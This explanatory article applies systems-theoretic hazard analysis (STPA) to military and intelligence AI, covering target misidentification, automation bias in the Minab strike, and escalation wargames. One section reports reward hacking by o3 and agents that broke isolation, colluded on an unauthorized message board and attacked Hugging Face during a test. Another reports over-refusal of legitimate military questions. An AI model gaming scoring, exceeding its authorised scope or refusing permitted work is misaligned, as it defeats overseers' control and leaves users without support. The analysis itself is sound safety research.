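# Systems-theoretic safety engineering for national security uses of AI

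## System safety and the national security uses of AI

System safety is the engineering discipline that finds and controls hazards across a whole system, from first concept to disposal. The system includes the people who operate it, the software, the machines, and the organisations that buy, maintain and command them. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes the aim as preventing the accidents that engineers can foresee and limiting the effects of those they cannot. The losses it considers include death, injury, destroyed property, a lost mission and environmental harm. Systems-theoretic safety engineering is a newer branch that explains an accident as a failure to control the system as a whole. Engineers are now adapting it to AI, including the AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies use.

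### Origins in the missile programmes

System safety grew out of US military aviation and rocketry after the Second World War. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has written much of its history and its newer theory. Her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and that 8,547 people died in them. The losses were usually blamed on pilot error. Many flight engineers in industry disagreed and argued that safety had to be designed into an aircraft, like performance and stability.

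Ballistic missiles exploded often, and because they had no pilots, the accidents could not be blamed on pilot error. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The designers of one silo had planned the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower it, still fuelled, to drain it after an exercise. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism failed in the last five feet, and the missile fell and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet across to about 100. Investigators found so many deficiencies, which would have cost so much to correct, that the government retired the missile and brought forward its successor, Minuteman.

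Until then the normal practice had been "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating a crash, fixing its cause and flying again. Leveson grants that this works well in civil aviation, where designs change slowly and old lessons stay valid. Missile designs changed fast, and testing could cover little of what might happen. A nuclear weapon also had to be safe the first time, as the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* stresses. The Air Force published the first military specification for system safety in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal safety programme in its contracts. In June 1969 the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) issued MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard for all its purchases. Defense Secretary William Perry abolished military standards in 1994 in favour of commercial ones. MIL-STD-882 had no commercial equivalent,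 so the department later readopted it in what Leveson calls a watered-down form. The present edition, MIL-STD-882E, ranks hazards by severity and likelihood.

Practitioners still have two habits from those years. They start early because, by an estimate Leveson cites, designers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions during the first phases of a project. They also rely more on analysis than on statistics, since a new design has no accident record.

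### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall gives way under pressure, and fragments hit someone. An engineer can break the chain with a thicker wall or a second valve, and can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the links. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, accepts that such models work well for physical parts and fairly simple systems, but objects to using them for systems that depend heavily on software.

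Multiplying the failure probabilities of parts makes sense only if the parts fail at random, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect one another through feedback. Software does not fail at random. Given the same inputs in the same state, it will normally do the same thing, even when that is wrong. A spare copy of software therefore helps less than a spare valve, and it can cause problems of its own. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software to protect against errors. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions.

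The chain of events identified in an accident also depends on the investigator. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon named Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The charts used R for Rozo, but in the computer R meant a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that fit these facts, including haste in the cockpit, the computer's design, the airline's training and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, so an investigator who stops at pilot error would leave the other six unaddressed.

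Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she set out at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012). In STAMP, safety means keeping a system's behaviour within limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. Broken parts still count as causes, but so do bad requirements, misleading displays, schedule pressure and weak regulation.

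The model uses only a few terms, and one landing accident at Warsaw, described in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for practitioners, is enough to explain them. Jet aircraft slow down on the runway with thrust reversers, which are dangerous in the air. The Airbus A320's software therefore blocked them until the sensors showed weight on the wheels and the wheels spinning. The runway at Warsaw was so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water. When the pilots called for reverse thrust, the software blocked it, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

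A **loss** is an outcome that the people responsible for a system will not accept, which here means deaths or a wrecked aircraft. A **hazard** is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. The hazard at Warsaw was an aircraft that does not slow down enough after landing; on a longer runway the same state might have harmed nobody. The **control structure** is a diagram of which people and components command which others, and what feedback returns. Here the pilots command the software, the software commands the reversers, and the sensors provide feedback. The **process model** is a human or machine controller's representation of the thing it controls. In the pilots' process model the aircraft was on the ground, but the software's process model, a few stored values, represented it as in the air. The software therefore blocked the reversers, which is correct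 for an aircraft in the air.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas teach on this basis. It has four steps:

1. The analysts define the purpose of the work: the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. They draw the control structure.
3. They go through the commands in it and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them, or holds them too long or too briefly.
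4. They write loss scenarios, which are causal accounts of how an unsafe control action comes about, or why a safe one has no effect.

For the A320, the third step would yield "the software withholds reverse thrust when the aircraft is on the runway", and the fourth would yield, among other scenarios, a runway too wet for the wheels to spin. A designer could then require evidence of landing that does not depend on the wheels. Two related methods use the same model. STPA-Sec extends the analysis to losses that an adversary causes deliberately, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) works backwards from an accident.

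### Safety, reliability, security and assurance

Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from losses, and it is a property of the whole system. Many failures endanger nobody, and some hazards arise without any failure.

Leveson and Thomas describe a planned test carried out while Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. One pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed his instructions and the software had worked as designed, so more reliable software would not have prevented the launch.

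Security concerns losses that someone causes on purpose. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson defines accidents to include both these and unintentional losses, because safety and security both arise from the way the parts of a system interact. Assurance, which is easy to confuse with safety, is justified confidence that a system is acceptable, and the work of gathering evidence for it. After the crash of a DC-10 near Paris proved that the aircraft's baggage door could fail, an interviewer asked the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration how he could still consider the door safe. "Of course it is safe, we certified it," he replied, in an account that Leveson quotes from the safety engineer C.O. Miller.

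People who evaluate AI can make a similar mistake when they test a model thoroughly and treat the result as a finding about the system around it. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue that most current methods examine a dataset, a model or a user's reliance on the model separately, and miss the hazards that arise from the connections between them. They applied STPA to three civilian systems: a sepsis warning for premature infants, an automatic insulin controller and a family of image generators. The four steps carried over, but needed adapting where a model was opaque, acted without a person, or produced complex output. The amount of adaptation varied with the kind of AI.

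### Five uses of AI in national security

The military range is at least as wide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the Department of Defense's AI in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* cites department officials' count of 378 reported use cases as of February 2026, where a use case is a specific scenario in which the department employs AI. A chatbot for paperwork would count as much as a tool that finds targets, so the total indicates breadth better than danger. GAO also looked more closely at ten projects. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes several of them. Most national security AI falls under one of five uses.

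The agency says that recognising targets in sensor data is the main priority in those projects. The best-known system is Maven, which the department started in 2017. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Army plans a similar system for its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle, whose sensors would find and track enemy drones.

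A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions in fast combat, when they are short of supplies and have no contact with higher command.

In uncrewed vehicles and weapons, the software's output moves a machine. US Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, a system meant to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously.

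Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have spread through intelligence and staff work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports on a November 2026 talk by Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. Hetrick said a tool his team built for writing spot reports, short accounts of an event as it happens, cut the job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. This is the developer's own figure and measures only speed. MeriTalk also quotes Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, who said a model given maintenance, supply and deployment records, each properly protected, could infer which units will soon have trouble being ready, even if no single document contained that assessment.

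The last use is agents that act on computer networks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that can carry out complex tasks autonomously and make decisions as conditions change. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing a system of agents for cyber operations. The agency's article describes it as drawing data from many sources into one interface built on a language model, but does not make clear how much the agents will do without a person.

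These uses overlap. The Navy is putting target recognition on uncrewed vessels, and the Marine Corps tool consists of agents. Counting the steps between the software's output and an action in the world helps with safety analysis. An analyst has a chance to notice when Maven mislabels a truck, but an agent with network access may act on its own mistake before anyone sees it.

### What sets the military setting apart

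Weapons are meant to cause some harm, so "no harm" cannot be the safety goal, and the analysts have to state which harm counts as a loss. For nuclear weapons, the extreme case, Leveson's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) concentrates on preventing inadvertent detonation or launch, and on the ability to intervene once someone has released a weapon. Under the rule in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, a hazard must be a state to prevent, never one that the system has to enter to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, although an aircraft in flight can crash. Likewise, "the weapon fires" is not a hazard, but "the weapon fires at something that no authorised person chose to attack" is. Switching a system off is not always safe either. A nuclear power plant can shut down when something goes wrong, but an air defence battery that shuts down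 during a raid exposes the people it protects.

An enemy also tries to make the system fail. The wet runway at Warsaw defeated the wheel sensors by accident, but an enemy who knew how the sensors worked would look for a way to cause the same failure deliberately. An estimate of how often a rare condition occurs by chance is much less useful once somebody can cause that condition. Attackers also use AI. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers used several AI agents to collect new attack techniques from security research, try malicious code against different security products, and report which versions escaped detection.

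Secrecy limits outside checks on national security AI. US civilian agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but these leave out sensitive and classified ones. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports* recounts that when GAO examined the inventories in 2023, only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information on every use. The public has even less information about military projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) calls GAO's survey of officials from ten projects, out of more than 300, a "rare look inside". The survey found gaps in how closely the projects follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. Outside researchers can buy access to a commercial chatbot and publish its errors, but they cannot do this with a classified targeting model, so anyone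 judging a safety analysis of such a model may have no independent result to compare it with.

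## The hazards that matter most in national security use

### How to rank hazards

MIL-STD-882E ranks hazards partly by likelihood, which is hard to estimate for military AI because most of these systems have a short service record, much of it secret. Analysts can still sort hazards early in a project using four criteria based on the design and the planned use.

Four factors determine which hazards matter most. The first is severity, meaning how many people could die or lose their liberty, and whether the mistake could widen a war. The second is whether anyone can undo the harm. An intelligence service can take a name off a watch list, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. The third is how fast the error spreads. A tired analyst misreads one photograph, while a faulty model update repeats the misreading in every unit that installs it. The fourth is whether someone can intervene, which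 requires a sign that something is wrong, enough time to act and a command that still works. An operator who can see a drone's video but cannot send it an order cannot stop it, even with enough time.

A workable rule is to rank hazards by severity first, then move up any whose harm is permanent, spreads quickly or leaves nobody time to act. This ranking does not reflect the strength of the evidence, which is weakest for some of the worst outcomes because they have not happened yet.

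### Wrong identification

A recognition model learns from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with which label. Given a new image, it typically returns a label and a confidence score, even if the image resembles nothing in its training data, and the score can be high when the label is wrong. An enemy can cause such errors with decoys or tampered data, but snow, smoke, a new camera angle or an unfamiliar style of building can also cause them.

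Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on satellite images in *WILDS*, a collection of tests of how models perform when conditions change. Their model sorted images into 62 types of building and land use, including schools and military facilities. They trained it on older images and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. Overall accuracy fell only from about 60 to 53 per cent, but it was about 32 per cent in Africa, the region where the model did worst, so a buyer who saw only the overall figure would have missed most of the problem.

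Military figures are scarcer. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), a Bloomberg report, gave some from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. No test design was published with these figures, which are now more than two years old.

In the most discussed recent case, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. The New York Times investigated and reported in August that software had selected the final target. According to The Insider's summary of the investigation, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to a particular station, then software reportedly trained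 to recognise propane tanks took over for the last stretch. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

Another summary, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), lists reasons to believe that no person was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas to receive an operator's signals. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. Ukrainian specialists said one of the computers was unencrypted and held terrain images and code listing the kinds of objects to attack.

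The evidence that the drone was fully autonomous is incomplete, although the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, treats it as settled. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the make from the pictures. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the Times article. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian specialists, who belong to one side of the war. Missing antennas alone prove little because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, a drone can fly a pre-programmed route. The same article reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο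 μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* also reports her caution that Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

Even if every detail is right, the Zaporizhzhia case is weak evidence of misidentification, because the software may have recognised the tanks correctly and then flown the drone into a wall. People had also chosen to send it to a petrol station in a city. The case better illustrates the problem of time to intervene, because nobody can call off a drone that receives no signals, even if someone notices civilians nearby.

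There are two reasons to be less pessimistic about this hazard. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that models that were more accurate under familiar conditions were usually more accurate under changed ones too, so progress tends to carry over. People also misidentify things, as when US pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. However, automation contributed to the Patriot missile fratricides of 2003. A fair test compares the model, the person and the two together under the same conditions.

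### Automation bias and tempo in decision support

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow a wrong recommendation despite having better information. Strictly, the bias is a cause, and the hazard is a state in which people have approved targets that nobody has adequately checked. A fast tempo makes that state more likely because people have less time to check each recommendation. A long run of correct recommendations also makes it more likely because it gives people reason to stop checking.

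*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias, in which students carried out simulated flight tasks with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students who had only the instruments. When it recommended something wrong, users followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, even though the correct readings were available. Students are not trained officers, but there is also evidence from medical professionals. *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of clinical software and calculated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

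Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied automation bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Over-trust is therefore not universal, and training may reduce it. But the participants were members of the public under no threat, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a targeting cell.

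The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows the pace such staff now face. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite the Washington Post, and the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo relays the same figure. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

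Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives a figure that looks the same but measures something else. It says that US forces *struck* more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Neither figure is broken down by how many targets the software found itself and how many it sorted from lists that people had drawn up years before. But we can roughly estimate how much checking is required. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Assuming a proper check takes half an hour, the day's list needs 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. The pace is dangerous unless there are enough reviewers to manage it.

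One of the first day's targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes Bloomberg's reconstruction of the strike, which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the rest of the compound, and images from the following year showed a football field and painted buildings. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility.

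Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag intelligence that was out of date or inconsistent. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. In STAMP terms, the staff's process model included a safety check that Palantir says it never agreed to provide. The usual human check was also missing. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site, and that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

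The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats Bloomberg's account that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI to be one contributing cause of this wrong strike, alongside flawed intelligence and old imagery. In October 2026 the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing and had not released a report. A United Nations fact-finding mission has published its findings, which Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission blamed a failure to update the intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

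The available accounts do not show that software chose the school on its own, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* is careful not to claim that it did. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final decision on what to attack. That may be true and still offer little protection, because a person who approves a target from an outdated record lacks the relevant facts. The Minab strike could also have happened without AI, given the same database and the same order to strike fast. Only the full report could establish how much the reliance on Maven mattered.

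### Language-model errors in intelligence analysis

A language model generates text that is probable given its training and the prompt. This process does not reliably distinguish statements drawn from a source from statements that are only plausible. In intelligence work, losing a qualification can do as much damage as inventing a detail. For example, a model may summarize "one untested source claims that the unit may have moved" as "the unit has moved". If somebody files that summary in a database, a later search can return it as apparent confirmation of the original report. Analysts call this circular reporting, and software can produce large amounts of it.

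Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of invented answers, in which models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, the models invented answers as much as 94 per cent of the time. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so the models it tested are several generations old. Its questions also test recall, whereas an analyst usually supplies documents and asks the model to work from them.

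Research on summaries comes closer to that task. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they condensed. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, and in a direct comparison their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to do so. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found similar problems with news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from popular assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them and serious sourcing faults in 31 per cent.

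These studies used open material and consumer products from 2025. A purpose-built tool that links every sentence to a document should do better because the analyst can check the link, though automation bias may keep a busy analyst from doing so. Human analysis is also an imperfect benchmark, since US agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002. This hazard looks moderate on the four criteria because several people normally read a report before anyone acts on it. It becomes much worse when the output goes straight into a target list.

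### Agents that exceed their authorised scope

Developers can rarely list every step an agent will take, such as running a program or opening a connection, so they give it a goal and some permissions. The hazard is that the agent may act on a system or use a method that nobody authorised. This can happen without malice. For example, an agent rewarded in training for a high score can learn to attack the scoring mechanism because doing so also raises its score.

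METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 tampered with or exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent on a different and broader set. One likely reason for the gap is that the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set. A single rate for "misbehaving agents" would therefore mean very little.

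In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of cyber skills. METR examined the episode in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

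The case ranks high on spread and also bears on time to intervene. OpenAI says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and that it identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An armed force whose agents entered a foreign network might learn of it from the other government.

One event is not enough to estimate how often this would happen in military systems. The agents at OpenAI were working on a hacking test, so they were already using intrusion skills, and a logistics agent with access to three databases has far less opportunity to intrude. Narrow permissions and real isolation would lower the risk, but the OpenAI agents were supposedly isolated too, so an analyst should ask who has tested the isolation and how.

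### Escalation between opposing systems

When two states each use software to interpret the other's moves and recommend responses, the two systems can form a feedback loop that neither designer tested, even if each works as designed. One system might classify an exercise as preparation for an attack and recommend an alert. The other side's system might then classify that alert as hostile and recommend a stronger one. Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down steeply within minutes. An exchange's automatic five-second pause in one key market stopped the fall, but two hostile states have no authority above them that could impose a pause.

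The newest experiment is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He set three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. In each turn a model assessed the situation, announced an intention and chose an action from a ladder ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated when time was running out.

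In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to teams simulated by language models, a human comparison that Payne's games lack. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. In an earlier test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each play eight invented nations over 14 turns. All five showed some escalation, which was hard to predict and included arms races and, rarely, nuclear use.

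These experiments do not predict what states will do. Rival ministries, allies, public opinion and officers' fear of dying influence a government's decisions, whereas a model in a game responds to a prompt. The results depend on which actions the designer offers and how the scenario is worded, as the effect of deadlines in Payne's study shows. Models have also learned from a large literature about crises that go wrong, and may simply be imitating it. The experiments do not match any known deployment, because they have the model make the leader's decisions, while armed forces mostly describe it as an adviser.

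The objections weaken conclusions about states more than conclusions about software. If a small change in the prompt changes the advice from restraint to attack, a staff officer should not rely on that advice in a crisis, whatever a president might do with it. Research with human players also supports concern about speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which people commanded forces with autonomous systems, and fast machine reactions led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

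### Unlawful surveillance and wrongful suspicion

Surveillance software can harm people by flagging the wrong person or by working as specified for a purpose that the law forbids. The first harm occurs largely because dangerous people are rare, so a search for them among millions will flag many innocent people even with a low error rate. Secrecy then removes the usual remedy, because people who do not know that a model flagged them cannot point out the mistake.

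*U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist as "Member of Al Qaeda"* (Currier, Greenwald and Fishman, 2015) gives a well-documented example. It reports on leaked slides about SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that analysed phone records from Pakistan to find couriers. SKYNET singled out Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief, who denied belonging to Al Qaeda or any similar group. He travelled to interview militants as part of his job, so his phone records resembled a courier's. The slides do not show whether anyone acted on the result.

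In wartime, people can be killed because they are wrongly suspected of being militants. *"Lavender"* (Yuval Abraham, 2024) reported the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about software that marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to these officers, the army knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong, and officers sometimes spent 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking sources. The testimony is detailed, but no outsider has been able to audit the figures.

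In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False match rates commonly differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller differences, in some cases too small to detect, so a buyer can avoid much of this error by choosing an accurate one.

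An accurate system can still be used unlawfully. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, in western China. The app directed officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or seldom socialising with neighbours. A more accurate version would have found more of these people. The engineering question in such a case is who has the authority to set the search terms and who can refuse them. A wrongful listing usually leaves more time for correction than a missile strike does, but it can affect a whole population before a court hears of it.

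### Systems that refuse or stall

Every hazard so far involves software doing something it should not. STPA treats failing to give a needed command as equally capable of causing a loss, and in defence it often is. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's automatic anti-missile gun was on standby.

Language models add a new form of this hazard, because developers train them to decline requests about violence. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald et al., 2026) tested 34 models on legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2 per cent of them. The researchers work for a company that builds military models, so they have an interest in the result, but such refusals would also be a problem for a medic asking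 about blast injuries. Removing the refusals can also weaken protection against unlawful requests, because the same training blocks both.

A supplier can also withdraw a system or limit its use. Kane and Chaudhry recount that in May 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on Claude, the Pentagon decided to expand the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers reduces dependence on any one, but each adds another model to evaluate. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that operators will bypass a system whose failures nobody has mapped. A unit that plans around a tool and then abandons it in combat may be worse off than one that never had it.

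### The argument that AI can reduce civilian harm

Some specialists think the greater danger is not using AI. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, start from how strikes have killed civilians, as when crews mistook them for fighters or people walked into the area after the last check. Software could watch for people entering the area, recognise protected symbols, or alert staff when a site no longer matches its description.

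Minab supports this argument as well as the opposite one. The walls and the football field had been visible in commercial images for years, and software is well suited to comparing old images with new ones. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. The reported remark does not include the number of strikes stopped, errors missed or false alarms raised.

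Whether such tools reduce harm depends on what they replace. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A change detector that alerts a well-staffed team adds a layer of protection, but if it replaces the team, there may be nobody to investigate the alert. Faster targeting can also cancel the benefit, because if the error rate halves while the number of strikes doubles, the number of wrong strikes stays the same.

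### The order of the hazards

If we start with severity, escalation ranks first, because a nuclear exchange is the worst outcome and is irreversible. Unchecked approvals and wrong identification come next, since both can kill within minutes. Unchecked approvals rank higher of the two because they let through errors from every source, including old databases. Agents acting outside their scope follow, because they act fast and the damage can spread. Missing support ranks beside them in air defence but much lower in office work. Wrongful suspicion and faulty analysis usually leave more time to respond, but either ranks higher if its output feeds a weapon.

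| Hazard, in order of rank | Main use | Best evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing systems drive each other to escalate | Decision support in a crisis | Wargames by Payne, Lamparth and colleagues, and Rivera and colleagues; one RAND game with human players | Weak for states; moderate for unstable model advice |
| People approve targets that nobody has adequately checked | Decision support for targeting | Laboratory and clinical studies; officials' accounts of Minab | Strong for the bias in general; moderate for targeting until the Pentagon publishes its report |
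| The system identifies a person or object wrongly | Target recognition, uncrewed weapons | *WILDS*; figures for Maven in snow; Zaporizhzhia | Strong for the loss of accuracy; weak for Zaporizhzhia as an example |
| An agent acts outside its authorised scope | Cyber operations | METR's 2025 counts and its report on Hugging Face | Strong that it happens; weak for how often in military use |
| The system refuses or stalls when people depend on it | Air defence, language-model assistants | The *Stark*; refusal tests by FitzGerald and colleagues | Moderate |
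| The system marks innocent people as suspects, or serves unlawful surveillance | Intelligence, policing, targeting | NIST's tests; SKYNET slides; testimony on Lavender; the Xinjiang app | Strong for face-matching errors; moderate for secret programmes |
| An intelligence report contains invented or overstated claims | Language models in analysis | HalluLens; studies of scientific and news summaries | Strong for open material; weak for classified work |

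## Choosing a hazard analysis method

Once analysts know which hazards matter most, they still have to work out how their system could lead to them. Most use one of four methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and hazard and operability study (HAZOP) are decades old, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) dates from the 2000s. Each method starts the analysis from a different point, which largely determines what an analyst is likely to miss.

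### How the four methods search

In FMEA, the analyst lists the parts of a design, writes down each way a part could fail, and traces what that failure would do to the rest of the system. Many teams then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

Fault tree analysis starts with one event to prevent, such as an accidental launch, and works back through its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. The analyst joins causes with "and" where all of them must occur and with "or" where one is enough. The finished tree yields the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the top event. If a cut set contains only one event, a single fault can cause the accident.

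HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a design section by section, states the intended behavior at each point, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" to it. "No flow" in a pipe might lead the team to consider a blocked valve as a cause. The same guide words work for data passing between computers.

In STPA, analysts start from losses and hazards, then examine the commands in the control structure for any that could lead to them. This can reveal a danger even when every part works.

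### One classifier under four methods

Suppose a company builds an image classifier to find armoured vehicles in the desert, and it meets its specification there. An army unit then uses it in a forested region, where it labels farm tractors as armoured vehicles with high confidence.

With FMEA, the analyst would list "wrong label" as a failure and trace its effects to a strike on a farmer. The search for causes would probably cover only the classifier and its camera, and miss the move to the forest, because no component has broken.

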